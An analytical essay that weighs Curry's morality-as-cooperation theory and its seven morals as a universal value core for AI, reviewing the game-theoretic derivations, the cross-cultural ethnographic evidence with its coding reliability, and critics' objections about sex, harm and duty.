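# Oliver Scott Curry's morality-as-cooperation theory as a universal value core for AI

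## What the theory says and where the seven morals come from

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the values that they should, but this definition doesn't specify whose values those are. People disagree about religion, sex, authority and property, both within and between countries, and a company that trains a system on one group's views passes those views on to everyone else who uses it. A short list of values that every society already accepts would make this problem much easier, and morality-as-cooperation (MAC) seems to offer one. MAC is the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation in human social life. Its current version yields seven morals: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fairness in dividing disputed resources, and respect for property.

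The theory comes from Oliver Scott Curry, research director of Kindlab at kindness.org and a research affiliate in anthropology at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Oliver Scott Curry* page. An early version, with four types of cooperation, appeared in his doctoral thesis, *Morality as Natural History* (2004). In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse checked the seven-part version against ethnographies of 60 societies and found none that rated any of the seven behaviours as bad. They did not propose the list as a set of values for AI. In a footnote to his thesis, Curry suggested programming human moral sentiments into a computer to test a psychological theory of those sentiments. The theory would pass if nobody could tell the computer's answers to moral questions from a person's.

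### Kin, coordination and exchange

The argument starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In a non-zero-sum game, unlike a zero-sum one, one party's gain need not be another's loss, and both can do better by cooperating. Curry and colleagues argue that natural selection gave humans instincts for exploiting such opportunities, that people later added their own rules and institutions, and that morality consists of all of these. They expect several kinds of morality because there are several kinds of non-zero-sum games, with different solutions.

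Family values come from kin selection. A gene can spread by leading its carriers to help relatives, who may carry copies of it. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is what the relative gains and *c* is what the helper loses, both in units of reproductive success. For full siblings, *r* is one half. Suppose someone has one fewer child because they helped a sister, and the sister has three more. Half of three is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the gene spreads. It would not spread if the sister had only one more child. For a first cousin, with *r* at one eighth, the same sacrifice would have to bring more than eight additional children. Curry and his co-authors derive the duties to care for children and help relatives from this logic. The ban on incest also belongs here, because inbreeding harms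 the reproductive success of close kin.

Group loyalty comes from coordination problems, in which people share an interest but must guess what the others will do. For example, two hunters might each gain 1 if they turn up at the same place and nothing otherwise. In his 2016 chapter *Morality as Cooperation*, Curry borrows an example from Darwin, in which hamadryas baboons turn over a heavy stone together and share the insects underneath. Customs, leaders, signals and badges of membership make it easier to predict what others will do. The resulting morals are joining in, adopting local conventions and favouring one's own group. Coordination problems explain the first two more directly than the third.

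Reciprocity addresses the problem of free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma in Curry's thesis, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so in a single meeting both defect and get 0. In repeated meetings with a partner who plays tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), a permanent defector gets 2 in the first round and 0 after that, while a cooperator gets 1 in every round. Cooperating therefore gives the higher expected total if the chance of another round is above one half. The theory groups trust, gratitude, guilt, making amends, forgiveness and revenge under reciprocity.

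### Settling conflicts without a fight

The other four morals come from conflicts over food, territory or mates. Both sides in a fight lose time and energy and risk injury, so the conflict isn't zero-sum, and both gain from a less harmful way to settle it. John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled this in 1973 in what is now called the hawk-dove game. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and losing a fight takes away 10 points. Hawks always fight and doves never do. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves average 2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4, and the dove gets 0.

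A population of doves, each averaging 2 per meeting, is unstable because a lone hawk would get 4 at every meeting. A population of hawks is also unstable, because a lone dove would get 0 while the hawks average −3. The mix is stable when both types do equally well. If a share *p* are hawks, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Everyone then averages 1.2, and 16% of meetings still end in a fight.

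Under a property convention, the possessor fights to keep the resource and the challenger withdraws. An individual who is the possessor half the time gets 4 in those meetings and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. That equals the doves' payoff, but this arrangement is stable because individuals who depart from it do worse. A hawk that ignores the convention gets 4 as possessor but −3 as challenger, an average of 0.5, and a dove that never defends its own holdings averages 1. Respecting property therefore counts as cooperation, because the one who holds back also gains over many encounters. Curry's example is the speckled wood butterfly, which claims patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An intruder normally gives up after a brief tussle, but when experimenters tricked two butterflies into "owning" the same patch, the butterflies fought for up to 40 seconds.

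The model has two limits that matter once property is treated as a moral. Any visible difference between the parties could settle the dispute as well as possession does, even the direction from which each approached. The average of 2 also assumes that everyone takes turns being the possessor. Someone who always arrives second gets 0 by following the convention and withdrawing, which is still better than the −3 from fighting.

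Rivals who differ in strength can settle a conflict by comparing their strength instead of fighting. Red deer stags competing for a harem roar at each other for several minutes, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has given way. The stronger stag wins, as it would have in a fight, and both avoid the worst of the harm. Curry derives the virtues of bravery, fortitude and generosity from the hawkish display in such contests, and humility, deference and obedience from the dovish response.

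Fairness comes from bargaining over divisible resources. "I cut, you choose" and splitting the difference are old examples. One solution to the bargaining problem divides the resource in proportion to each side's power, so the shares are equal only when the sides are equally powerful. Fairness in this sense is narrower than social justice. It describes a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and a weak party may get little.

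### What counts as cooperation

Curry uses "cooperative" to describe behaviour that secures a mutual benefit in one of the games the theory describes, whereas in everyday English a cooperative person is nice or does what others ask. In the reply to critics printed with the 2019 paper, Curry and colleagues contrast cooperation with altruism. They expect morals to be ultimately self-serving, at least genetically, and they expect people to prefer whichever cooperative arrangement favours them most. They consider kindness too general a category, because kindness to a brother, to a teammate and to a stranger who may repay it solves different problems. The theory includes obedience only as a way of settling contests, so an AI assistant that does whatever its user asks is obedient but not necessarily cooperative in Curry's sense.

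Curry's theory counts revenge as cooperative behaviour because it can deter future cheating. Curry calculates that if cheating gains 10 and victims catch half the cheats, a penalty of 20 cancels the expected gain. The 2019 coding scheme puts seeking revenge for an injury under reciprocity, alongside forgiving people who apologise. But in the thesis, Curry also acknowledges that feuds follow when peaceful settlement breaks down, and that retaliation among primates may be plain coercion. Human vendettas may also be coercion. Revenge supports cooperation only where it deters more harm than it provokes, which the game-theoretic model does not guarantee.

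Bravery counts as cooperative partly because a credible show of toughness can end a dispute before it becomes a fight, and partly because risky displays often help bystanders. Male Arabian babblers, small social songbirds, compete for status by standing guard against predators, giving up feeding time and safety to do so. The derivation fits this kind of courage better than heroism in battle, which the coding scheme also includes. In battle, one side usually gains what the other loses, so the cooperation exists only within each army.

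### Comparison with moral foundations theory

The best-known rival list comes from moral foundations theory (MFT), which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues. Its first version had five foundations: care, fairness, ingroup loyalty, authority and purity. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) introduces a questionnaire for the seven morals and compares the two lists. The table follows its account of MFT.

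| MAC moral | Problem it solves | Nearest part of MFT |
|---|---|---|
| Family values | Sharing resources with kin | None; two questionnaire items, under fairness and ingroup |
| Group loyalty | Coordination | Ingroup |
| Reciprocity | Social exchange | Shares a heading with fairness; no questionnaire items |
| Bravery (later "heroism") | Contests: hawkish display | None, though heroism is among the ingroup virtues |
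| Respect for superiors (later "deference") | Contests: dovish display | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness |
| Respect for property | Recognising possession | None; one item on inheritance, under fairness |
| No separate moral | | Care |
| No separate moral | | Purity |

Curry and his co-authors accept that people care about suffering and disgust, but deny that either forms a moral domain of its own. People condemn murder and approve of self-defence, though both do harm. On this account, that is because murder breaks cooperation while self-defence protects it. On purity, they argue that avoiding rotten fruit is not a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering one's mouth is, because it puts other people at risk. Critics dispute both arguments, and sexual morality is even harder for the theory to explain.

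MAC's advantage is that it gives a reason for each item on its list. Haidt and his colleagues have called their own original list somewhat arbitrary and invited additions to it, according to the questionnaire paper by Curry and colleagues. But the number seven does not follow from game theory. Curry began with four types of cooperation, and the present count depends on choices such as treating display and deference as two morals when they are halves of one strategy. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab at Oxford speaks of "at least" seven, and names sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty among the values that the theory has yet to explain. Honesty is a conspicuous omission if the theory is to supply values for an AI system.

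### When the morals conflict

The seven morals will sometimes conflict. The theory's rule for such cases, given in a footnote to the 2019 paper, is that people will judge a cooperative act bad only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation. Bank robbers who stand by one another are loyal to their group, but people condemn them because their teamwork undermines wider cooperation. People can likewise approve of an uncooperative act, such as an employee disobeying her boss to report a crime.

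The footnote gives no measure of size. "Larger" might mean more people, a greater total benefit or a longer-lasting arrangement. The robbers are an easy case because almost any measure gives the same answer. Curry describes a harder case in the abstract of *Morality as cooperation*, where a person is about to join the defence of a country under attack when their mother calls to say that she is seriously ill. Counting the people involved favours the country, but the chapter cites Confucian ethics as a tradition in which duty to family came before every other duty. Without a measure, the prediction is also hard to refute, because after people have condemned an act, one can nearly always find some larger cooperation that it damaged.

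### Function, approval and justification

According to MAC, morality exists because it solves problems of cooperation. The games and the animal cases are relevant to this claim about function. The 60-society study tests a descriptive claim, that people everywhere call the seven behaviours good. Either claim could be true without the other. People might praise bravery everywhere for reasons unconnected with the origin of morality, and a society might condemn a practice that helped it cooperate. Someone choosing values for an AI system also needs a normative claim, that the seven behaviours really are good.

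Curry argued in his thesis that nothing can fill this gap. In his view, no standard of goodness exists outside human psychology, so it makes no sense to ask whether moral values are morally justified. He compares goodness to sweetness, arguing that once we have an evolutionary explanation of why humans find sugar sweet, there is no further question about whether it is really sweet. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom he quotes, thinks that explaining morality this way still leaves open the question of what people really ought to do.

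Curry does not treat evolved approval as decisive. He writes that moral intuitions suited Stone Age problems and may misfire on modern ones. He suggests that alarm about cloning may be a false positive and neglect of the environment a false negative. Better rules might feel wrong, just as a healthier diet tastes worse. A developer who adopts the seven morals because everyone approves of them is therefore adding their own premise that an AI system should do what everyone approves of.

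## The evidence that the seven morals are universal

Whether the seven morals are universal depends partly on what "universal" means. It can mean that no society considers any of them bad, that every society has all of them, that all societies rank them the same way when they conflict, or that people everywhere think of morality as the same seven domains. These claims need different evidence. If the ethnographies of a society never mention dividing a disputed resource, they contain no evidence that anyone there condemns the practice, but also no evidence that the society has that moral. Two societies could approve of all seven morals and still disagree about whether a woman should report her brother for theft.

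### Does any society rate them as bad?

The main question of the 60-society study was whether the seven morals are universal. Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), an archive of ethnographies, and took a random sample of well-documented societies from six regions of the world. Sampling across regions reduces the risk of counting neighbouring societies that copied a custom from each other as separate evidence. The team gathered the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms, then searched the whole archive for more by subject heading and keyword. This gave 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. The search terms, listed in the supplement, include words of blame as well as praise. For family they include "nepotism" as well as "loyalty" and "duty", so the search could also find passages condemning favouritism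 towards relatives.

Coders then decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or morally bad. 761 paragraphs did, and because some covered more than one behaviour, they yielded 962 observations. The behaviour was presented as morally good in 961 of them.

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Curry and colleagues suggest that respect for a hawkish trait outweighed respect for property in this case, and add that seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk treat respect for property as good. Their explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the theory's rule that people approve of an uncooperative act only when it serves some larger cooperation, since it is hard to say what larger cooperation open theft serves.

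The result contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that hardly any rule of virtue escapes condemnation in some society. But the evidence is much stronger for some morals than for others, because the texts mention some in far fewer societies. Respect for property turned up in 54 societies, and fairness, meaning compromise over disputed resources, in only nine. If one society in ten condemned fairness, a random sample of nine would still include none of those societies 39% of the time. If one in ten condemned respect for property, a random sample of 54 would miss them all only 0.3% of the time.

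The categories are also broad, so a society can approve of a category without approving of everything in it. Reciprocity, for instance, includes revenge. In earlier research that Curry and colleagues summarise, 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate. Revenge is therefore far from universally approved, even though no paragraph in the 60-society study presented reciprocity as bad.

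### Does every society have all seven?

Curry and colleagues found respect for property in 90% of the 60 societies, family values in 78%, group loyalty in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, respect for superiors in 58%, bravery in 53% and fairness in 15%. The average society had 4.4 of the seven. The study found most of the morals in most of the societies, but at most nine societies can have had all seven, because fairness appeared in only nine.

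Curry and colleagues argue that these figures are too low because the records are thin. The ethnographers were not looking for the seven morals and mentioned them only in passing. Across the 60 societies, the number of morals found rose with the number of paragraphs in the archive, with a correlation of 0.43. They conclude that differences in coverage could explain much of the variation between societies. However, a correlation of 0.43 means that the amount of text accounts for only about 18% of the variation (0.43 squared), so some of the gaps may be real.

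Of the seven morals, fairness is the one the study most likely undercounts. The coders counted a passage only if dividing something settled or prevented a conflict, and they left out general praise of sharing, which was common. Evidence from outside the archive also suggests that fairness is more widespread than the study's figure of 15%. The supplement by Curry and colleagues describes experiments in 15 small-scale societies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experimenters found fairness in every society, although its extent varied with how much people traded in markets. These results make a true figure of 15% hard to believe, though they don't settle the matter, because people can play fairly without regarding fairness as a moral duty.

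### How reliable was the coding?

Two of the authors, Curry and Mullins, coded all 3,460 paragraphs and compared their decisions. They judged that 1,426 contained relevant material, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those. This coder never saw the other 2,034 paragraphs, so nobody else could have found any counterexample that Curry and Mullins overlooked there.

The two sets of codes agreed in 87% of 9,982 decisions on the paragraphs that the third coder did see. Most of the morals don't come up in most paragraphs, so two coders who ticked boxes rarely and at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Overall, kappa was 0.58, which Curry and colleagues call moderate. It ranged from 0.75 for property to 0.14 for fairness, with group loyalty at 0.47.

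The fairness figure of roughly 0.14 is corrected for chance agreement. The authors and the third coder agreed in 87% of cases, marking fairness as present in 22 paragraphs and absent in 1,219. The authors also found it in 37 paragraphs where the third coder did not, and the third coder, who had been counting sharing of every kind, found it in 148 where the authors did not. Given how often each side said yes, chance alone would produce about 85% agreement, so the coders achieved only about 2 of the 15 percentage points available above chance. The three coders then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on everything, which left 17 paragraphs on fairness.

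These disagreements affect the findings on prevalence more than those on approval. The coders disagreed about whether a moral was present but, according to Curry and colleagues, never about whether a paragraph was positive or negative. Resolving the disagreements differently would have changed the 15% figure for fairness, but no society would have been coded as disapproving of it.

A more serious problem with the 961 positive observations is that the coding rules made approval easy to find. The rules counted "the mere mention" of family loyalty or property rights as moral approval, but an ethnographer who writes that a group has property rights may only be describing who controls what. Some of the category names also imply a moral judgement, because calling an act "heroic" praises it and calling it "stealing" usually condemns it. The rules required respect for property "at least" within the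 group, so a society that praised raids on its neighbours could still count as respecting property. These problems don't explain the lack of negative observations, because the coders also looked for condemnation of the cooperative behaviours and found almost none. But they do make some of the 961 observations weaker evidence of approval.

### Machine reading of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to look for the seven morals in 256 societies, including the original 60. They first built the Morality-as-Cooperation Dictionary (MAC-D), which has a list of English words for each moral, from their own suggestions and those of five colleagues. They expanded the lists with a database of related words and removed the irrelevant results by hand. In the finished dictionary, "clan" is listed under family, "gallant" under heroism and "split the difference"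 under fairness. The computer then calculated the percentage of words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics that came from each list.

The differences between regions were small. By the paper's measure of effect size, region accounted for less than 6% of the variation in any moral, and how a society gets its food accounted for at most about 2%. Regional averages could still differ a good deal. For example, heroism words made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. An imprecise measure of the morals would also tend to produce small effects, because random errors obscure real differences.

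The measure was imprecise. For the original 60 societies, Alfano and colleagues could compare the computer's results with the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs in which the human coders had found family values, or 80%, but it also flagged 469 of the other 2,298. Only 19% of the 579 paragraphs it flagged therefore matched the human coding. Paragraphs without family values were so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produced more false alarms than correct results, as happens in medical screening for a rare disease.

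The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each moral. Kappa measures how closely the computer's coding of individual paragraphs matched the human coders'.

| Moral | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by computer | Other 196, by computer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family values | 78% | 88% | 78% | 0.25 |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% | 0.10 |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% | 0.21 |
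| Bravery (heroism) | 53% | 92% | 78% | 0.13 |
| Respect for superiors (deference) | 58% | 92% | 81% | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% | 0.08 |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 76% | 0.23 |

The figure for bravery rose partly because the definition changed, as the dictionary also counts generosity as heroism. Alfano and colleagues accept that the computer overestimates how common the morals are. They argue that because the percentages of moral words are similar in both groups of societies, the error is probably about the same in both, and so is the true prevalence. But the computer found each of the seven morals 7 to 19 percentage points less often in the other 196 societies. The larger study makes it likely that most of the morals exist in most societies outside the original sample, but its exact percentages aren't very reliable.

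The study also cannot show that these societies approve of the seven morals. Alfano and colleagues point out that a sentence calling it good to help one's family would get the same score as a sentence calling it bad. They give the example of the Gospel of Matthew, where a word count would find many references to family even though Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father. They think this is probably not a major problem, since 99.9% of the observations in the earlier study were positive. That is a reasonable assumption, but it means the evidence about approval still comes from the original 60 societies.

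### The apparent counterexamples

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several that seem to contradict the theory. One ethnographer reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Their heroes are healers, and proud or violent-tempered men are misfits. Another writes that the Navajo see no moral obligation to repay a gift or help, although a third reports that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt. There are also more cases of admired theft. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, Greek shepherds admired animal thieves who got away with it, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance.

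The authors think these cases show the seven morals competing with each other rather than a rejection of any of them. This explains the thefts fairly well, since the ethnographers themselves say that people admired the thief's courage or skill. It explains the !Kung case less well, because the passage doesn't name any other moral that outweighs bravery. Defenders of the theory could reply that healing also displays skill, which MAC counts among the heroic virtues, but it would be very hard to find a society that lacked a category this flexible.

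The !Kung and Navajo cases are mainly evidence against the claim that every society has all seven morals. They describe people who attach no value to fighting or see no duty to repay, which is different from condemning bravery or thinking repayment wrong. The 60-society study had no code for such indifference, although Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed such cases and saw none. Ethnographers also disagree about the Navajo, so the conclusion depends heavily on which one is read. Because Alfano and colleagues made only spot checks, nobody knows how many similar passages the archive contains.

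### Do societies rank them alike?

Neither study of the archive measured how societies rank the seven morals. The hand coding recorded only whether a moral was present and whether it was considered good or bad. The word counts can't be used to compare one moral with another, because the word lists differ in length and some contain much more common words.

The 60-society study also found 18 passages in which two of the morals conflicted. Family was one of the two sides in 14 of them, and in nine of those the other side was group. The ethnographers presented these conflicts as dilemmas, without calling either side bad. Curry and colleagues had the impression from their reading that societies ranked the morals differently. Family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others, and some societies demanded revenge where others put the peace of the group first. The theory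 predicts such differences, because people who face different problems of cooperation should prioritize different solutions. If the prediction is right, there is no universal ranking of the morals.

Surveys suggest that the strength of these values also varies, but how much depends on the question. According to the summary by Curry and colleagues, a study of about 90 countries found that differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in answers about cooperative matters such as lying, compared with 22% for reproductive matters such as homosexuality. But in a study of 30 countries, such differences accounted for about 29% of the variation in how strongly people felt obliged to their families. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz compared 20 countries in 1992 and found that tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, and self-direction in societies built on contracts.

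Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study that compared language models' estimates with a larger set of people's answers about the seven morals themselves, collected in 63 countries and 29 languages. Dolan reports that the models' estimates were far off for non-Western populations, but gives no figures for how strongly people in each country endorsed the seven morals or which they put first. Even if people everywhere rated all seven highly, those ratings would not show how they rank them. For example, if someone gives both family and fairness the top score, we still don't know which they would put first when a relative applies for a job.

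### Do people's minds contain the same seven domains?

Ethnographies describe what a society praises but cannot show how its members' moral views relate to one another. Curry developed the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q) with Chesters and Van Lissa to test this. In one part, people say how relevant each of the seven morals is when they judge right and wrong, and in the other they say whether they agree with statements about it. If the seven morals are real divisions in people's minds, a person's answers about property should resemble each other more than they resemble that person's answers about family or bravery.

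Four studies using the questionnaire found support for seven separate domains. The seven-domain model fitted the answers about relevance better than the answers about agreement. People seem to recognise seven kinds of moral consideration, but their verdicts don't divide as neatly, and the verdicts matter most for finding out which values people hold. The questions were written to cover seven morals, so a good fit shows that people can tell the seven apart, but it cannot rule out an eighth domain, such as honesty, that the questionnaire doesn't ask about.

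Psychologists have since tried versions of the questionnaire in Turkey, Iran, Italy and Brazil, a much narrower range of societies than the archive covers. In 2024 Alfano and colleagues were still calling for answers from representative samples across cultures, which they need to test whether people's values follow the cooperation problems they face.

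## Whether morality is more than cooperation

People everywhere could approve of the seven morals and still hold others that have nothing to do with cooperation. The theory claims both that people call cooperative behaviour good and that everything they call good is cooperative, but the 60-society study tested only the first claim. According to Alfano and colleagues, morality is "all" about cooperation in MAC and "mostly" about it in moral foundations theory. *Morality is fundamentally an evolved solution to problems of social co-operation* (Gellner, Curry and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*, debates the claim in its title, which is weaker than "all" because "fundamentally" leaves room for exceptions.

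The ethnographic archive already contained material for testing whether morality extends beyond cooperation. In the 60-society study, 78% of the paragraphs contained no moral judgement of any of the seven cooperative behaviours. Many of these paragraphs may only describe customs, but Curry and colleagues report also finding moral views on laziness, chastity, hospitality, gossip and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect. They left these views for later research.

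The journal printed four commentaries with the paper. Herbert Gintis of the Santa Fe Institute supports the theory. The psychologists Paul Bloom, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, and the philosopher David Wong, accept that cooperation explains much of morality, but not that it explains all of it.

### Sex, corpses and violence

Bloom's main counterexample is sex. He writes that no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation, homosexuality, bestiality, rape and infidelity, and that people outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are hardly upset that he cooperates badly. Bloom thinks much of sexual morality is accidental, because people misapply a disgust that evolved for other purposes.

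In their reply, Curry and colleagues suggest that sexual morals solve the cooperation problems that arise in sexual life. They offer an explanation based on each of the theory's seven types of cooperation.

| Type of cooperation | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Helping kin | Incest is wrong because inbreeding harms close relatives' reproductive success |
| Coordination | Marriage is good because parents gain by raising children together, and promiscuity threatens this |
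| Exchange | Infidelity breaks a bargain of sexual exclusivity for resources |
| Hawkish display | Virility and chastity show value as a mate, while masturbation and bestiality suggest that a man can't attract one |
| Dovish display | Eloping defies the elders who arrange marriages |
| Division | Monogamy shares out mates equally |
| Possession | Luring away someone's partner resembles theft, and some societies have treated rape as theft |

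The explanation of infidelity is convincing, because the faithful partner has kept a bargain and lost by it. The explanation of why people condemn bestiality is much weaker. It might account for pity or ridicule, but people who fail to attract a mate in other ways don't usually provoke outrage. Treating rape as theft may describe some old laws, but it makes a husband or father the injured party and doesn't explain why people think rape wrongs the victim. The reply doesn't explain the condemnation of homosexuality, which was also on Bloom's list.

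Having seven explanations to choose from also makes it easy to explain both a rule and its opposite. Division is supposed to explain why people prefer monogamy. But Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021) point out in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* that the Afar of Ethiopia value polygamy. A defender of the theory could attribute this to hawkish display, since having several wives advertises status.

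Later researchers have drawn testable predictions from some of these ideas. Curry and Sznycer (2023), in *A broader theory of cooperation can better explain "purity"*, predict that people will see sexually unattractive traits as morally bad even when self-control isn't involved, and say that people do. Fitouchi and Nettle (2025), in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, ran five experiments with more than 3,000 participants. They conclude that people condemn gluttony, drinking and masturbation because they think these pleasures weaken self-control and make people less cooperative.

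Both explanations account for distrust better than they account for punishment. Someone who distrusts a glutton can simply choose another partner, whereas punishing the glutton takes effort and risks retaliation. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, had already criticized evolutionary theories for concentrating on conscience and neglecting the condemnation of others. The commentary *Puritanical morality* (2023) argues that puritan values developed as a means of coercion and control. If so, one party gains at the other's expense, which is not cooperation in Curry's sense.

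Bloom also doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one. Curry and colleagues put the disposal of corpses under public health, since a rotting body endangers other people. Hygiene explains why people remove bodies, but not why they care how it is done, since a mass grave can be as hygienic as separate graves.

His simplest example is punching a stranger in the face, which he expects people in any community to condemn. He adds that even the youngest babies psychologists can test object to such attacks, and suggests that this may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions. Curry and colleagues reply with their distinction between murder and self-defence, and add that people should see harm in a zero-sum contest as morally neutral.

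Bloom could accept the distinction, because people can think harm is wrong in itself and still allow it for a good enough reason. The claim about zero-sum contests is riskier for the theory, since people condemn massacres of civilians even in wars that one side must lose. A defender could answer that enemies cooperate when both sides spare civilians. A better test would be the case of someone who tortures a stray animal in secret. If people condemned this just as strongly when it had no effect on any human relationship and revealed nothing about how the torturer treats people, harm would seem to be a moral concern separate from cooperation.

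### Cows and kidneys

Smith and Kurzban argue that some moral rules make everyone worse off. Their first example is the ban on killing cows in India. They say it has led to overgrazing and to the starvation of people and cattle, and that it has nothing to do with how people treat one another.

Curry and colleagues are "not so sure". They suggest that people may protect cows as members of the family, as symbols of the group, out of gratitude for what cows provide, or because cows signal wealth. The reply gives no evidence for choosing between these explanations, but they lead to different predictions. If gratitude explains the ban, the ban should be weaker for animals that provide nothing. If the cow is a symbol of the group, people should mind more when a member eats beef than when an outsider does. Until someone tests these predictions, the reply shows only that the ban can be described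 in the theory's terms.

Smith and Kurzban's second example, the ban on selling kidneys, is harder for the theory to explain. A sale between a willing donor and a patient benefits both, so it is ordinary cooperation, yet many people think it is wrong. They may fear that sales would exploit the poor or discourage free donation. Smith and Kurzban cite research suggesting that such fears are exaggerated, and conclude that people really object because they believe the human body is sacred.

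That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can object out of exaggerated fears. An experimenter could tell participants that sellers are well off and that free donation hasn't fallen. If most still objected, the fears would not be the reason. Curry and colleagues instead reply that evolved strategies will sometimes misfire on new problems such as organ transplants. This is probably true of any evolved strategy, so it supports their theory only if they can say which strategy is misfiring and why.

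### Sacrificing one to save five

In the trolley problem, killing one person would save five others. Smith and Kurzban point out that people judge the killing impermissible, even though they think saving five lives is the larger form of cooperation. This seems to contradict Curry's rule that a larger cooperation outweighs a smaller one.

Killing one person to save five can count as cooperation. Suppose six people must choose a rule before they know which position each will be in. Each has a five in six chance of surviving if the rule is to save the five, but only a one in six chance if the rule forbids the killing. All six do better under the first rule, just as everyone gains from respecting property if they take turns being the possessor. A defender of Curry's theory might object that this isn't cooperation because the person killed gets nothing, but a better argument is that a general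 permission to kill would make everyone less safe.

Curry and colleagues reply that morals are conditional rules, not open-ended calculations of the best outcome. People apply strategies that evolved because they worked well enough in the past, even where another choice would do more good. This explains the trolley judgements reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the rule about larger cooperation, because people who don't compare outcomes can't reliably favour the larger one. The two are compatible only if the rule describes a tendency. If it does, the trolley problem doesn't refute it, but the universal condemnation of bank robbers gives it little support.

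Smith and Kurzban also report that people are more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judge both acts equally wrong. Kin selection can explain the greater willingness, since five siblings carry more copies of a person's genes than one. But if the instinct to help kin is part of morality, we would expect people to judge the sibling case less harshly too. The reply doesn't discuss this result.

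Their last objection is that people prefer moral rules that benefit themselves. In one experiment, two players worked to earn a sum of money, and the first did three times as much work as the second. The first player then chose between splitting the money equally and taking three quarters of it. First players thought the unequal split was fairer, while second players thought the equal one was. Curry and colleagues expect this self-serving preference, and either split is better for both players than no agreement. But their coding scheme counts both equal division and division by contribution as fairness, so the two players can both value fairness and still disagree about how to divide the money.

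The two sides use some of the same research on sex to support opposite conclusions. Kurzban and others found that people who invest heavily in one monogamous relationship are more likely to oppose recreational drugs, perhaps because they associate drugs with promiscuity. Smith and Kurzban see this as self-interest at other people's expense, while Curry and colleagues cite the study to explain why people condemn casual sex as a threat to cooperation between parents. Both can be right, because a rule can help couples cooperate while disadvantaging everyone else. In *Considering the role of self-interest in moral disciplining*, Moon (2023) likewise argues that self-interest probably influences moral judgements even when people rely on cooperative principles.

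### Why cooperation feels like a duty

Bloom asks why people see cooperation as a duty, rather than just liking it the way they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, but presumably have no idea of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't be enough to produce morality. The question of duty is also a problem for Curry's comparison of goodness to sweetness, because people don't think others have a duty to enjoy sugar.

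Curry and colleagues answer that moral judgements feel objective because whether behaviour promotes cooperation doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and because other people impose the demands of cooperation on us. They also cite the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that treating moral demands as external helps people cooperate. Stanford's argument explains why a sense of duty would be useful once people had one. The appeal to objectivity is less convincing, because which foods keep people alive is also an objective matter, and rats face objective problems of cooperation without developing ethics.

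Gintis gives a better answer to the point about animals in his commentary. He describes society as a game whose rules people invent and rewrite through politics. Other animals' social rules are in their genes, but humans can't rely on that, so they need a moral sense that makes them enjoy following the current rules, feel ashamed of breaking them and take offence when others do. On this view, the sense of duty comes from living under rules that people can change, not from cooperation alone.

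Philosophers have raised a similar problem about evolutionary game theory. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov 2026) describes a game in which two players divide a cake by each demanding 3, 5 or 7 tenths of it. They get what they demand if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and nothing otherwise. In a population where everyone demands half, someone who demands 7 tenths always gets nothing, so demanding half is the best policy. The philosopher Justin D'Arms objected that the players need no guilt about taking too much, because noticing the lost cake is enough to change what they demand. The models therefore explain why people behave fairly but not why they feel bound to.

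Volkov responds that modelers can include emotions such as guilt if they define them by their effects. Guilt might, for example, lead someone to pay in a café even when they could leave without being caught. Game theory could therefore explain a sense of duty. But the simple games from which Curry derives the seven morals contain only payoffs, so the explanation has to come from elsewhere.

### What could refute the theory?

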